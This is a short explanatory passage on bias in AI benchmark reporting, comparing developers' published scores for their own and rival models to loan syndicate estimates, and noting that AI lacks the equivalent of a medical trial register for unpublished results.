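Loan syndicates have a closer equivalent in AI, because developers sometimes publish scores for competitors' models. A model might have one score from its own developer and several from rivals on the same benchmark. But lenders in a syndicate all benefit from a low estimate, while an AI developer benefits from a high score for its own model and low scores for its rivals' models. If every developer overstated its own model's score by 2 points and understated the others by 2, the gap would be 4 points, twice the developer's own bias. A rival might also copy the published score instead of running the test, which would hide the bias completely.

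AI evaluators have one advantage over medical researchers, because they can retest the same model on the same questions instead of comparing different drugs in different trials. But AI has no equivalent of a trial register. Developers don't have to announce their tests in advance, so outsiders can't count the results that were never published.
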